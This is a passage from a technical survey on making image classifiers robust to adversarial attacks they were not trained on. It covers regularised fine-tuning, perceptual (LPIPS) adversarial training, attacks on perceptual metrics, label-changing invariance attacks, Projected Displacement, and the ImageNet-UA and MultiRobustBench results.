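where d₁(x) is the largest distance that N₁ allows between the logits of an altered image and those of x itself, and d₂(x) is the same for N₂. The proof uses the triangle inequality. If one attack moves the logits by at most d₁ and the other by at most d₂, the two attacked images have logits at most d₁ + d₂ apart.

D accounts for sampling error. For a loss between 0 and 1, 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the formula gives D = 0.014. It should give twice that, because the difference between two such losses can range from −1 to 1, an interval of length 2, and the proof assumes length 1. The statistical step also requires a fixed network, as Nern and colleagues point out for their own version. The bound therefore holds on fresh test images but not on the images used to train the network.

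A shorter argument gives a tighter bound. If N₂ lets the adversary leave the image unchanged, the worst loss under N₂ is at least the loss on the original. The gap is then at most ρ times the average of d₁, plus the sampling error, with no d₂ term. This bound depends only on the logit distance for the more damaging attack, whereas Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues take their theorem to suggest that lowering the distance for either attack can narrow the gap. If warps do more damage than noise, making the logits less sensitive to noise is guaranteed to narrow the gap only if their sensitivity to warps falls too. Assuming that it does is the same kind of assumption as an expansion function, and it has to be tested by experiment.

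### Fine-tuning as new attacks appear

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues consider a defender who learns about attacks one at a time, for example when researchers publish a new one. They set a loose limit on the worst-case loss over all known attacks for a grace period after each discovery, and a strict limit after that. Retraining from scratch may take longer than the grace period. Fine-tuning the deployed network is faster, but the network may lose its robustness to earlier attacks.

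Their remedy, adversarial l_2 regularisation, adds a penalty λ · d(x) during initial training and every round of fine-tuning. Here d(x) is the largest distance between the logits of the original image and those of an altered one, under the attack the network is currently training on. This penalty is never larger than the variation penalty, and it is at least half as large because the logits of two altered images can be no farther apart than the sum of their distances from the original's. Computing it requires a search for only one altered image, and a single gradient step was enough.

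In the main experiment, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues trained a large CIFAR-10 network on l_2 noise for 100 epochs. They then introduced StAdv, l_∞ noise and ReColorAdv in turn, fine-tuning for ten epochs after adding each one. They compared three ways of fine-tuning: on the newest attack only, on all known attacks with max training, and by sampling one known attack per batch, with harder attacks chosen more often.

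| Network | Unaltered | l_2 | StAdv | l_∞ | ReColorAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training on l_2 noise | 91.2% | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
| Initial training, regularised | 89.4% | 69.8% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 65.5% | 31.3% |
| After all four: newest only | 90.4% | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% |
| After all four: newest only, regularised | 90.5% | 61.6% | 25.8% | 27.4% | 69.3% | 19.2% |
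| After all four: max | 83.6% | 66.2% | 57.5% | 37.8% | 69.3% | 36.0% |
| After all four: sampling | 86.6% | 68.8% | 44.8% | 36.0% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| After all four: sampling, regularised | 87.6% | 68.1% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 72.4% | 34.9% |

Most of the benefit comes from the initial training. The regularised network had a union accuracy of 31.3% after training only on l_2 noise, higher than the 29.4% the unregularised network reached after sampling from all four attacks. Three rounds of regularised fine-tuning then added less than four points.

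The penalty also reduces forgetting. Training on StAdv alone cut accuracy under l_2 noise from 69.7% to 45.5% without the penalty and from 69.8% to 62.2% with it. In the next round, training on l_∞ noise alone cut accuracy under StAdv from 54.5% to 11.2% without the penalty and from 61.5% to 47.3% with it. Even so, a network that never trains on old attacks again ends up with much lower union accuracy than one that does.

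The StAdv and ReColorAdv figures may be somewhat too high, because these tests used only 20 optimisation steps, and longer attacks tend to find more failures.

Regularised sampling took 26.9 hours in total, compared with 61.1 hours for max training from scratch, which reached a union accuracy of 37.4%. Unregularised fine-tuning with max took about the same total time as regularised sampling and had a slightly higher union accuracy, but it scored four points lower on unaltered images. The regularised method spends more time on the initial training and less on each update. Its last round took 3.4 hours, compared with 8.5 for max. This suits a defender who has time before deployment but must respond quickly afterwards.

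The CIFAR-10 results carry over only partly to ImageNette and CIFAR-100. The penalty gave a much smaller gain on ImageNette and generally none on CIFAR-100, and training from scratch beat fine-tuning on both. Across 144 pairs of an initial and a new attack on ImageNette, adding the penalty only during fine-tuning usually raised union accuracy, by up to 8.7 points.

Results with a simpler penalty cast some doubt on how much the theory explains. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues penalised how far random noise moves the logits, instead of searching for the version of an image that moves them most. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on one kind of adversarial noise and tested them on 12 attacks, including simulated snow, JPEG compression and elastic distortion.

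| Training | Unaltered | Training noise | Average over 12 attacks | Union of 12 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_2 noise | 91.1% | 70.0% | 44.3% | 0.1% |
| l_2 noise, worst-case penalty | 89.6% | 70.3% | 48.9% | 5.9% |
| l_2 noise, random penalty | 88.3% | 66.7% | 49.2% | 6.2% |
| l_∞ noise | 85.5% | 51.0% | 48.7% | 1.3% |
| l_∞ noise, worst-case penalty | 83.2% | 51.5% | 50.0% | 5.5% |
| l_∞ noise, random penalty | 78.0% | 40.6% | 51.6% | 8.4% |

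The bound concerns worst-case distances, but penalising random ones protected the networks at least as well against the full list of attacks. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a general smoothing of the network's output. However, the random penalty reduced accuracy more on unaltered images and under the training noise. The two penalties differed more in fine-tuning, where the random one lowered union accuracy for many pairs of attacks.

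A smaller gap is also not always better for a defender, since the gap can grow while both losses fall. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues tracked the difference between the union loss and the loss on unaltered images while fine-tuning networks trained on l_2 noise to resist StAdv. This gap rose and fell with the logit distances, as the theory predicts, and was smaller with regularisation, but it grew during fine-tuning in every run. In the regularised runs, both losses fell, and the loss on unaltered images fell faster. Without regularisation, the union loss rose.

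Forgetting remains a problem in later work. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) attributes it to how diverse and aggressive adversarial examples are, and proposes a network with several expert modules and routers that select and combine those modules. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Under Data Scarcity*, study a defender who has only a few adversarial examples of each new attack. This is harder than the setting above, where the defender could run every known attack on the whole training set.

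## Distances based on perception and on labels

A defender who cannot list the attacks in advance could train against every small change, using a better definition of "small" than a pixel norm. A change could count as small if people cannot see it, if the original and changed images have similar meanings, or if the true label stays the same.

Suppose someone edits a photograph of an English foxhound in a field and replaces the dog with an Irish wolfhound in the same pose. Anyone comparing the two pictures will see the difference, but the meaning is similar because both show a large dog standing in a field. Whether the label changes depends on the task. An ImageNet classifier should change its answer because ImageNet has a separate class for each breed, but a CIFAR-10 classifier should not, because CIFAR-10 labels both breeds "dog".

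Laidlaw and colleagues chose imperceptibility as their criterion. They suppose a true perceptual distance d*, which measures how different two images look to people, and a threshold below which nobody can tell them apart. Their ideal N(x) contains every image within that threshold of x. It excludes an image of a road sign with a bright sticker added, because the sticker is easy to see, even though it leaves the label unchanged. Nobody can compute d*, so they replaced it with a distance calculated by a neural network.

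### LPIPS

That distance is LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. It comes from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), which found that the internal activations of image networks match human judgements of similarity much better than earlier measures do. This held even for networks that had learned without labels. Laidlaw and colleagues calculate the distance as follows:

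1. Run both images through a network and record its activations at several layers. Layer l gives a grid of w_l × h_l positions, with a list of numbers at each position.
2. Scale every list to an l_2 length of 1.
3. Divide the numbers from layer l by √(w_l · h_l), so that layers with large grids do not dominate, and join them all into one long vector φ(x).
4. Take the l_2 distance between the two vectors: d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖_2.

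The original version also learns weights for the activations from human judgements, which Laidlaw and colleagues leave out.

They usually compute the distance with AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, using five layers whose activations are never negative. Two lists of these activations, each scaled to length 1, are at most √2 apart, so the distance over all five layers cannot exceed √10, or about 3.2. They usually test with a bound of 0.5, which lets each list turn by about 13 degrees if a change affects all positions and layers evenly.

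### Attacking and training within the distance

The set of images within a given LPIPS distance has no simple shape, so projecting onto it at every step is slow. The Lagrangian perceptual attack instead puts the bound into the objective as a penalty:

maximise over x′: [ max_(i ≠ y) z_i(x′) − z_y(x′) ] − λ · max( 0, d(x′, x) − ε ),

where z_i is the network's score for class i. The first part is the lead of the strongest wrong class over the right one. The penalty is zero inside the bound ε and grows with the distance outside it. The attack starts with λ = 0.01 and multiplies it by ten after any round that ends outside the bound. After five rounds, it projects any image that is still outside back to the bound.

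Perceptual adversarial training minimises the worst loss a faster version of this attack can find. The faster version raises λ from 1 to 10 within a single run and skips the projection, so some training images exceed the bound. The distance can be computed with AlexNet or with the network being trained.

To check LPIPS against human perception, Laidlaw and colleagues collected 14,000 judgements from participants on whether two photographs were the same, covering seven attacks at three strengths each. The correlation between an attack's average LPIPS distance and the share of people who noticed it was 0.94. LPIPS did better than l_2 distance even with an untrained network. But the correlation is between averages over many images, so it is weak evidence of how well LPIPS ranks individual pictures.

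### Results and costs

The table gives results on ImageNet-100. The JPEG attack alters the numbers that JPEG compression uses to store a picture. The union covers the five attacks from l_∞ noise to ReColorAdv. The last column shows results for the Lagrangian attack with AlexNet's distance and a bound of 0.5.

| Training | Unaltered | Union | l_∞ | l_2 | JPEG | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
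| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| l_∞ noise | 81.7% | 0.5% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.0% |
| l_2 noise | 75.3% | 12.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 0.5% |
| One of the five at random | 78.6% | 0.9% | 38.3% | 26.4% | 61.3% | 1.4% | 32.5% | 0.2% |
| Perceptual, own distance | 72.6% | 32.5% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 2.4% |
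| Perceptual, AlexNet distance | 75.7% | 25.5% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 1.6% |

Perceptual training with the network's own distance gave a union accuracy of 32.5%, although the network had trained on none of the five attacks. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 16.5 points lower than with ordinary training, but only 2.7 points lower than with l_2 training. A network trained with AlexNet's distance was about as accurate on unaltered images as the l_2-trained network and had twice its union accuracy.

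On CIFAR-10, perceptual training with the network's own distance was about as good as max training on the attacks themselves. Union accuracy was 21.9% for perceptual training and 21.4% for max training, which took about four times as long. The result depends heavily on the training bound, however. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 cut union accuracy to 4.9%, and projecting the training images back to 0.5 cut it to 5.8%. (Adding the variation penalty makes a small bound more useful.)

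The Lagrangian attack reduced accuracy on ImageNet-100 to 2.4%. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the attack as imperceptible, but participants noticed its changes in 27% of pairs, compared with 12% for the l_2 noise in the table. The comparison is fairer with the perceptual bound halved to 0.25, where participants noticed the attack's changes in 14% of pairs. At that bound, the attack still succeeded 76.5% of the time against a perceptually trained network, while l_2 noise succeeded 59.0% of the time against an l_2-trained one.

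Part of the collapse comes from measuring distance differently in training and testing. Accuracy was 39.6% when the attack used the trained network's own distance, with a bound of 0.25 because these distances tend to be about half as large as AlexNet's. But the network trained with AlexNet's distance also fell to 1.6%, so this mismatch cannot be the main cause. The training attack, which used 10 steps and no search over λ, was much weaker than the test attack, and the networks probably learned to resist only the weaker one.

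### Whether the five attacks were unseen

Laidlaw and colleagues call the five attacks unseen because perceptual training never runs them, but they also describe noise and spatial changes as nearly contained in the perceptual threat model. If the threat model used in training already contains the test images, ordinary adversarial training should produce good results on them, and those results show nothing about new kinds of attack.

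The reported distances partly address this objection. On CIFAR-10, the average test attack was 0.88 from the original image by the trained network's own distance, 76% beyond the training bound of 0.5. It was 1.13 away by AlexNet's distance, 13% beyond the bound of 1 used for that version. Typical test images were therefore outside the nominal training bound but not far outside it, so the tests resemble a moderate increase in radius more than a new kind of change.

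The method is also meant to cover many attacks with one set. Noise, warps and recolourings have similar LPIPS distances, but their l_∞ or l_2 distances vary enormously, so a norm ball that held them all would be too large to train on. The ImageNet-100 results are therefore good evidence that one perceptual set can cover several known attacks with acceptable trade-offs, but much weaker evidence that it protects against attacks nobody has thought of.

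Random corruptions are a more independent test. Laidlaw and colleagues measured the extra errors caused by 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage, as a fraction of AlexNet's extra errors. On ImageNet-100 the fraction was 0.37 for perceptual training with the network's own distance, 0.41 for l_2 training and 0.55 for ordinary training, so perceptual training has only a small advantage over l_2 training.

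### Fooling the distance itself

LPIPS uses a neural network to compute distance, so an attacker can fool it as well as the classifier. The threat model may then exclude an invisible change because its LPIPS distance is large, and nobody trains or tests against that change. It may also include a conspicuous change whose distance is small, which requires the classifier to keep the same output when the output should change.

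Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the first error in *R-LPIPS*. They searched for l_∞ noise of up to 0.05 that maximised the LPIPS distance between an image and its original, and the distance exceeded 0.5 for nearly every ImageNet-100 validation image. They call such noise nearly imperceptible, which is doubtful because participants in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues noticed weaker noise, of 8/255, in 39% of pairs. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) compares metrics with people more directly. It found that imperceptible changes often reverse which of two images is closer to a reference according to a metric, while human opinion stays the same.

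*E-LPIPS* (2019) demonstrated the opposite error on 30 photographs. Its attack pulled each photograph towards a very different picture while keeping the perceptual distance small. With LPIPS as that distance, the image moved about five times as far in l_2 distance as with E-LPIPS, a metric that compares the two images under many random transformations.

Ghazanfari and colleagues instead made the metric robust by adversarial training. Each training example consists of a reference image, two distorted versions and people's choice of the closer one. At each step, an attack alters one of the distorted versions before the metric is trained on the human choice. On distortions produced by neural networks, the new metric, R-LPIPS, agreed with people about as often as LPIPS did (83.0% against 83.5%). Under l_∞ noise of 8/255, agreement fell for both metrics, but R-LPIPS did modestly better (75.2%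 against 70.0%).

They then used R-LPIPS to bound the Lagrangian attack. The accuracy of two perceptually trained CIFAR-10 networks fell from 2.1% and 9.8% under the LPIPS bound to 0.0% and 0.2% under the R-LPIPS bound. Both bounds were set at 0.5, but R-LPIPS gives much smaller distances for the same noise. The new bound may therefore allow larger changes, so the drop doesn't clearly show that a better metric makes a stronger attack.

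More recent metrics use larger networks. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) builds its metrics on versions of CLIP made robust to attack, and reports the best robustness so far. DreamSim combines three large image networks and is closer to a measure of similar meaning than LPIPS is. According to *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024), its training used about 20,000 sets of three synthetic images, for which people had chosen the more similar ones. If E(x) is the vector that the combined networks produce for image x, then

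DreamSim(x₁, x₂) = 1 − E(x₁) · E(x₂) / ( ‖E(x₁)‖_2 · ‖E(x₂)‖_2 ),

which is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Layout, pose and content all affect the distance. DreamSim is also vulnerable to adversarial changes.

### Changes that alter the label but not the answer

Even a perfect measure of similarity would not determine which changes a classifier should ignore, because two similar pictures can belong to different classes. Changing 20 pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5. A classifier that still labels the image a 3 is wrong, but tests of robustness inside a norm ball count this as a success.

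Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call such an image an invariance-based adversarial example. Write O(x) for the label people would give to x. The altered image x′ then satisfies

f(x′) = f(x), but O(x′) ≠ O(x).

They found extreme cases in networks with no adversarial training. They built an ImageNet classifier that can run backwards. Its final layer holds 1,000 class scores and many other numbers that don't affect the classification. They combined the class scores from one photograph with the other numbers from a second, then ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second photograph but had exactly the class scores of the first. The classifier's error rate was 29.5%, similar to standard networks of the time. A gradient-based version of the attack also worked on an ordinary network.

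Training inside a norm ball can make this problem worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a digit classifier that first turns every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black. This makes it highly robust to l_∞ noise on MNIST, where most pixels are close to 0 or 1. But if someone adds grey strokes just below 0.5 to an image of a 1, so that people read it as a 4, the black-and-white version stays the same and so does the classifier's output.

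*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect with human labels. For each of 100 MNIST test digits, the attack rotated and shifted training digits of other classes, picked the closest match and moved the test digit towards it. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand within the same limits. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The last two columns of the table show how often each network agreed with people on the digits whose label had changed.

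| Permitted change | New label, automatic attack | New label, edited by hand | Ordinary network agrees | l_∞-trained network agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels (about 26 on average) | 55% | – | 80% | 56% |
| l_∞ of 0.3 | 21% | 26% | 33% | 0% |
| l_∞ of 0.4 | 37% | 88% | 51% | 16% |

The l_∞-trained network's predictions never matched people's new labels at a radius of 0.3, the radius used in its training. This result comes from a small number of digits, but the pattern held across defences and grew stronger with the training radius. Even training at a radius below 0.1 made networks more vulnerable to these changes than ordinary training did.

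A robustness certificate does not protect against changes that alter the label people would choose. Tramèr and colleagues tested a published classifier proven to label at least 87% of test digits correctly under any l_∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time and the label people chose 63% of the time. On the 50 edited by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label is right throughout the ball.

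These classifiers still do well on ordinary MNIST digits because all the digits are centred and upright, so crude features can predict the class. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, and moderate noise barely affects that count. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to training, networks agreed with people more often, but networks trained on large l_∞ noise still did worse than an undefended one.

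It is less clear how much this matters for photographs. An l_∞ radius of 0.3 is almost ten times the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues point to defences that aim for 32/255 on CIFAR-10, a radius large enough for changes to turn one class into another. They also replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, at an l_2 distance of 19, while random noise with the same l_2 norm was invisible. A classifier whose output stays the same under every change of that size must give the goldfinch and pineapple images the same label. The usual radii for photographs are much smaller, and there is little evidence that many such replacements fit within them.

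### Why no simple distance can match the labels

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the labels if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Pixel norms are not aligned. Under any distance that is not aligned, some image x is closer to an image x₂ of another class than to an image x₁ of its own class. A training radius around x that is too small to reach x₂ leaves x₁ unprotected. A radius large enough to cover x₁ also covers x₂, and the classifier then has to give x₂ the wrong label.

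An aligned distance would remove this dilemma, but finding one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a distance and one labelled example of each class, any new image would be closest to the example of its own class, so copying that example's label would always be correct. LPIPS and DreamSim can improve on pixel norms, but a fixed radius in either will therefore still include some changes that alter the label or exclude some that don't.

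### Projected Displacement

A threat model can also use labelled examples directly. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, measure how far a change moves an image towards examples of other classes. For an image x, a change δ and stored training images x̃ of the other classes, their Projected Displacement is

PD(x, δ) = max over x̃ of: max( δ · (x̃ − x), 0 ) / ( ½ · ‖x̃ − x‖_2² ),

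where the dot multiplies matching pixel values and adds up the results. Moving halfway along the straight line to some x̃ gives at least 1. Moving at right angles to every such line, or away from every x̃, gives 0. For ImageNet, they store 50 images per class, so each photograph has 49,950 images of other classes to compare with.

The earlier picture has a black left half and a white right half. Suppose the only stored image of another class is black on top and white below. The two pictures differ in 512 of their 1,024 pixels, by 1 in each, so ‖x̃ − x‖_2² = 512.

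- Moving the vertical edge one pixel to the right turns 32 white pixels black. The 16 in the top half now match x̃, and the other 16 do not count because x and x̃ were both white there. PD is 16 / 256, or about 0.06.
- The most damaging l_∞ noise of 8/255 moves all 512 differing pixels towards x̃ by 0.031. PD is again about 0.06.
- Blending the two pictures equally gives a PD of 1.

The shifted edge, which has an l_∞ distance of 1, is thus no more of a threat than faint noise. But turning the whole picture mid-grey also gives a PD of exactly 1, so a limit of 1 allows a blank image.

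The factor of ½ is a rule of thumb. Muthukumar and colleagues also give an exact version, in which they consider every direction that leads to another class and divide by the true distance at which the label first changes. Any change that alters the label then has a PD above 1, so a perfect classifier is robust to every change with a PD of at most 1. Computing this version requires the true label of every possible image, so the difficulty that Tramèr and colleagues identified applies here too.

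The practical version needs no trained network. PD doubles when the change doubles, so an attack that leaves the permitted set can return to it by shrinking δ. Evaluators can also build knowledge of the task into PD, for example by counting only the main object's pixels. In one photograph, this lowered the PD of a change to the background from 1.4 to 0.

### Comparison with DreamSim

Muthukumar and colleagues applied 30 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths, to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They treated all of these changes as safe, meaning that the label stays the same. For unsafe changes, they replaced a photograph with one from another class. No limit on l_∞ distance could exclude the unsafe changes without excluding many safe ones. A limit on either PD or DreamSim could exclude the unsafe changes and keep most of the safe ones.

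Replacing an entire photograph is an easy case, and it closely resembles how PD chooses its directions. Subtle edits, like those Tramèr and colleagues made to digits, would be a harder test. PD might miss some of them because a rotated or shifted example of another class can lie in a direction that no stored image covers.

The two measures also make different mistakes. The table gives their values for one photograph of a lionfish. The limits are those Muthukumar and colleagues used to separate low threats from high ones, roughly half the average value for unsafe changes.

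| Change to the photograph | l_∞ (limit 0.5) | PD (limit 1) | DreamSim (limit 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement with another class | 0.90 | 3.30 | 0.64 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Motion blur | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Change of perspective | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Brightness | 0.47 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Hue shift | 0.55 | 1.53 | 0.36 |
| Snow | 0.82 | 2.53 | 0.53 |

PD allows the noise that DreamSim excludes, but it excludes the change in brightness. Both exclude the hue shift, although changing a lionfish's colour does not change its correct label. An evaluator concerned about lighting or colour should therefore not rely on PD alone.

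Muthukumar and colleagues also tested six ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench. They ran AutoAttack with an l_∞ radius of 16/255, then moved each attacked image into the set that PD permits. This raised accuracy from 25% to 32% for the most robust classifier and from 4% to 17% for the least robust. In their notation, the PD limit is also 16/255, about 0.06, which is far below the value of 1 in their theorem. AutoAttack did not search within the smaller set, and an attack that did would probably find more failures.

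## How defences fare against attacks they were not trained on

Perceptual training, variation regularisation and regularised fine-tuning all improved robustness to attacks left out of training. But the tests mostly used the same few attacks: l_p noise, StAdv and ReColorAdv. A defence can do well on a short list because the attacks overlap with the one used in training. Three benchmarks use longer lists.

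### Attacks with hidden parameters

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, introduced ImageNet-UA, a set of attacks for classifiers of ImageNet photographs. Most of them share one design. A program A takes an image x and a list of numbers δ, and draws the altered image A(x, δ). The threat model is

N(x) = { A(x, δ) : ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε },

so the norm limits the hidden numbers and not the change to the pixels. On-manifold attacks have the same structure, but they need a trained decoder to draw the image. Here ordinary graphics code does it. The code is differentiable, so PGD can adjust δ in the way it usually adjusts pixels.

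Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rewrote the paper in 2023 under the same title, with nineteen attacks. Five of them show the range:

- Fog adjusts the parameters of an algorithm for drawing random fog.
- Snow adjusts the intensity of individual snowflakes.
- Elastic warps the image like StAdv, but blurs the displacement field to keep it smooth and puts a fixed limit on its size.
- JPEG adds noise to the frequency values in which JPEG compression stores small blocks of the picture.
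- Texture draws the outlines of objects in black and chooses how far to whiten every other pixel, which removes surface detail but keeps the shape.

Optimising the attack causes most of the loss in accuracy. When Kaufmann and colleagues tried 1,000 random settings of δ per image, accuracy was still 74.1%, while a gradient search cut it to 7.2%. For rotations, grid search was stronger than gradient search, but a rotation and shift has only three parameters, and snowfall has far too many for a grid. Kang and colleagues noticed that optimised snow was a stronger attack than heavy random snow, despite being lighter.

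People can still identify the objects in most attacked images. In a multiple-choice test with four raters per image, the majority chose the right label for 95.4% of unaltered photographs and 91.2% of attacked ones. Accuracy was lowest for Glitch, which greys out the image and shifts its colour channels in horizontal bars. Raters labelled 80.2% of Glitch images correctly and called 16% too corrupted or ambiguous, so some classifier errors on these images may reflect lost image content rather than a weakness in the classifier.

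### Two scores for one benchmark

The 2019 and 2023 versions of ImageNet-UA use different scores. In 2019, Kang and colleagues compared each network with specialists, meaning ResNet-50 networks trained against the attack in question. For an attack A at six strengths ε_1 to ε_6, the score of a network f is

UAR(A) = 100 × Σ_k Acc(A, ε_k, f) / Σ_k ATA(A, ε_k),

where ATA is the best accuracy that any specialist reached at that strength. Suppose the specialists keep 80%, 70%, 60%, 50%, 40% and 30%, and the tested network keeps 60%, 45%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%. The sums are 330 and 165, so UAR is 50. The overall score, mUAR, is the mean over l_1 noise, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor, which covers the picture with striped noise.

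The 2023 score, UA2, has no specialists in it. It is the plain average of a network's accuracy under eight attacks, each at one medium strength:

UA2 = (1/8) · Σ_A Acc(A, ε_A, f).

JPEG, Elastic, Snow and Gabor remain from the earlier list. The other four are Glitch, Wood (rings like wood grain), Kaleidoscope (coloured polygons) and Pixel (coarse blocks). Fog and Texture are among eleven extra attacks, which developers may use to tune their defences.

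An mUAR of 50 means that a network is about half as accurate as the specialists, while a UA2 of 50% means that it classifies half the attacked images correctly. mUAR accounts better for differences in difficulty between attacks. UA2 is easier to compute and interpret, but its ranking depends more on attacks where networks differ widely in accuracy than on attacks that defeat nearly all of them.

### More noise training, less general robustness

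Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks on ImageNet-100, each against one kind of attack at one strength. The table shows the networks trained on l_∞ noise.

| Training radius | Unaltered | UAR for l_∞ noise | mUAR, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
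| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Noise training helps against the other attacks up to a radius of 4/255 or 8/255. Beyond that, robustness to noise keeps improving for a while, but robustness to the other attacks declines. An evaluator who tested only l_∞ noise would pick one of the last two networks.

Lower accuracy on unaltered images does not explain the decline, since a network trained on very large l_2 noise had 68.3% accuracy on them and still had an mUAR of 50.5. Kang and colleagues conclude that heavy l_∞ training makes a network fit one kind of distortion too closely. The best l_2-trained network scored 50.7, and training on both norms, which took twice the computation, raised the best score only to 50.9.

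### Large networks without adversarial training

By 2023, some networks that had never trained on an attack were doing better than noise-trained ones. The l_∞ column below gives accuracy under ordinary PGD at 4/255.

| Network | Unaltered | l_∞ noise | UA2 | JPEG | Elastic | Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, l_∞ 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 11.8% | 0.7% |
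| ResNet-50, l_2 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 39.7% | 11.9% | 0.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 39.1% | 16.1% |
| ConvNeXt-base, l_∞ 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 39.0% | 23.8% | 2.5% |
| ViT-base, l_∞ 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 52.6% | 26.3% | 8.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.3% | 42.6% | 46.2% |

ConvNeXt-V2-large fails on every image under l_∞ noise but has nearly twice the UA2 of the noise-trained ResNet-50, so robustness to noise is not necessary for robustness to these other attacks. This does not show that noise training is useless, because the two networks differ greatly in size, design and training data. An undefended first-generation ConvNeXt the size of ConvNeXt-base (89 million parameters) had a UA2 of 9.7%, while ConvNeXt-base with noise training reached 22.3%.

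DINOv2 ranks first, but its lead over the noise-trained ViT-base comes entirely from the Kaleidoscope attack. Over the other seven attacks, DINOv2 averages about 25% and ViT-base about 28%.

The attacks on DINOv2 may also have been too weak. Kaufmann and colleagues repeated the l_∞ test with two of AutoAttack's improved versions of PGD, and DINOv2's accuracy fell from 15.3% to 0.0%. The noise-trained ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%. The eight attacks behind UA2 use the same plain PGD that left DINOv2 at 15.3%, so its UA2 score of 27.7% may be considerably too high.

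Defences meant to generalise made modest gains. On ImageNet-100, perceptual adversarial training had a UA2 of 26.2%, compared with 25.0% for training on large l_2 noise. Adding variation regularisation to perceptual training raised UA2 to 29.5% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 75.0% to 69.4%. In Laidlaw and colleagues' own tests, perceptual training beat l_2 training by about seven points on average across five attacks. The l_2-trained networks in the two comparisons differ, but the smaller lead on new attacks suggests that the original five favoured perceptual training.

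On CIFAR-10, MNG, which trains on several l_p norms, scored a UA2 of 51.1%. Kaufmann and colleagues compare this with 21.4% for an l_2-trained network, but their l_∞-trained network reached 39.8%, so the gain over the better baseline is about 11 points. PixMix, a simple augmentation, raised the UA2 of another l_∞-trained network from 41.4% to 47.4% and also improved its accuracy on unaltered images.

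### The worst of 180 attacks

An average can hide a complete failure against one attack, so *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) also reports each network's worst result. The paper tests 16 CIFAR-10 networks on nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, for a total of 180 attacks. The types are l_1, l_2 and l_∞ noise, StAdv, Elastic, ReColorAdv, two JPEG attacks and attacks bounded by LPIPS. No network had trained on all nine types.

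Their main measure, the competitiveness ratio, also uses specialists. For a network h and an attack P,

CR(h, P) = 100 × acc(h, P) / acc*(P),

where acc*(P) is the accuracy of a small network, a ResNet-18, trained on that attack at that strength. If the specialist keeps 60% and h keeps 45%, the ratio is 75. One ranking uses the average ratio over all 180 attacks, and another uses the lowest.

The best average was 67.76, for a network trained with MNG and extra data. The best worst-case ratio was 3.30, for a network that used perceptual training with variation regularisation. The other 15 networks had lower worst-case ratios. A specialist cannot exceed 100% accuracy, so the network with the 3.30 ratio classified at most 3.3% of images correctly under its worst attack, while random guessing would get 10%.

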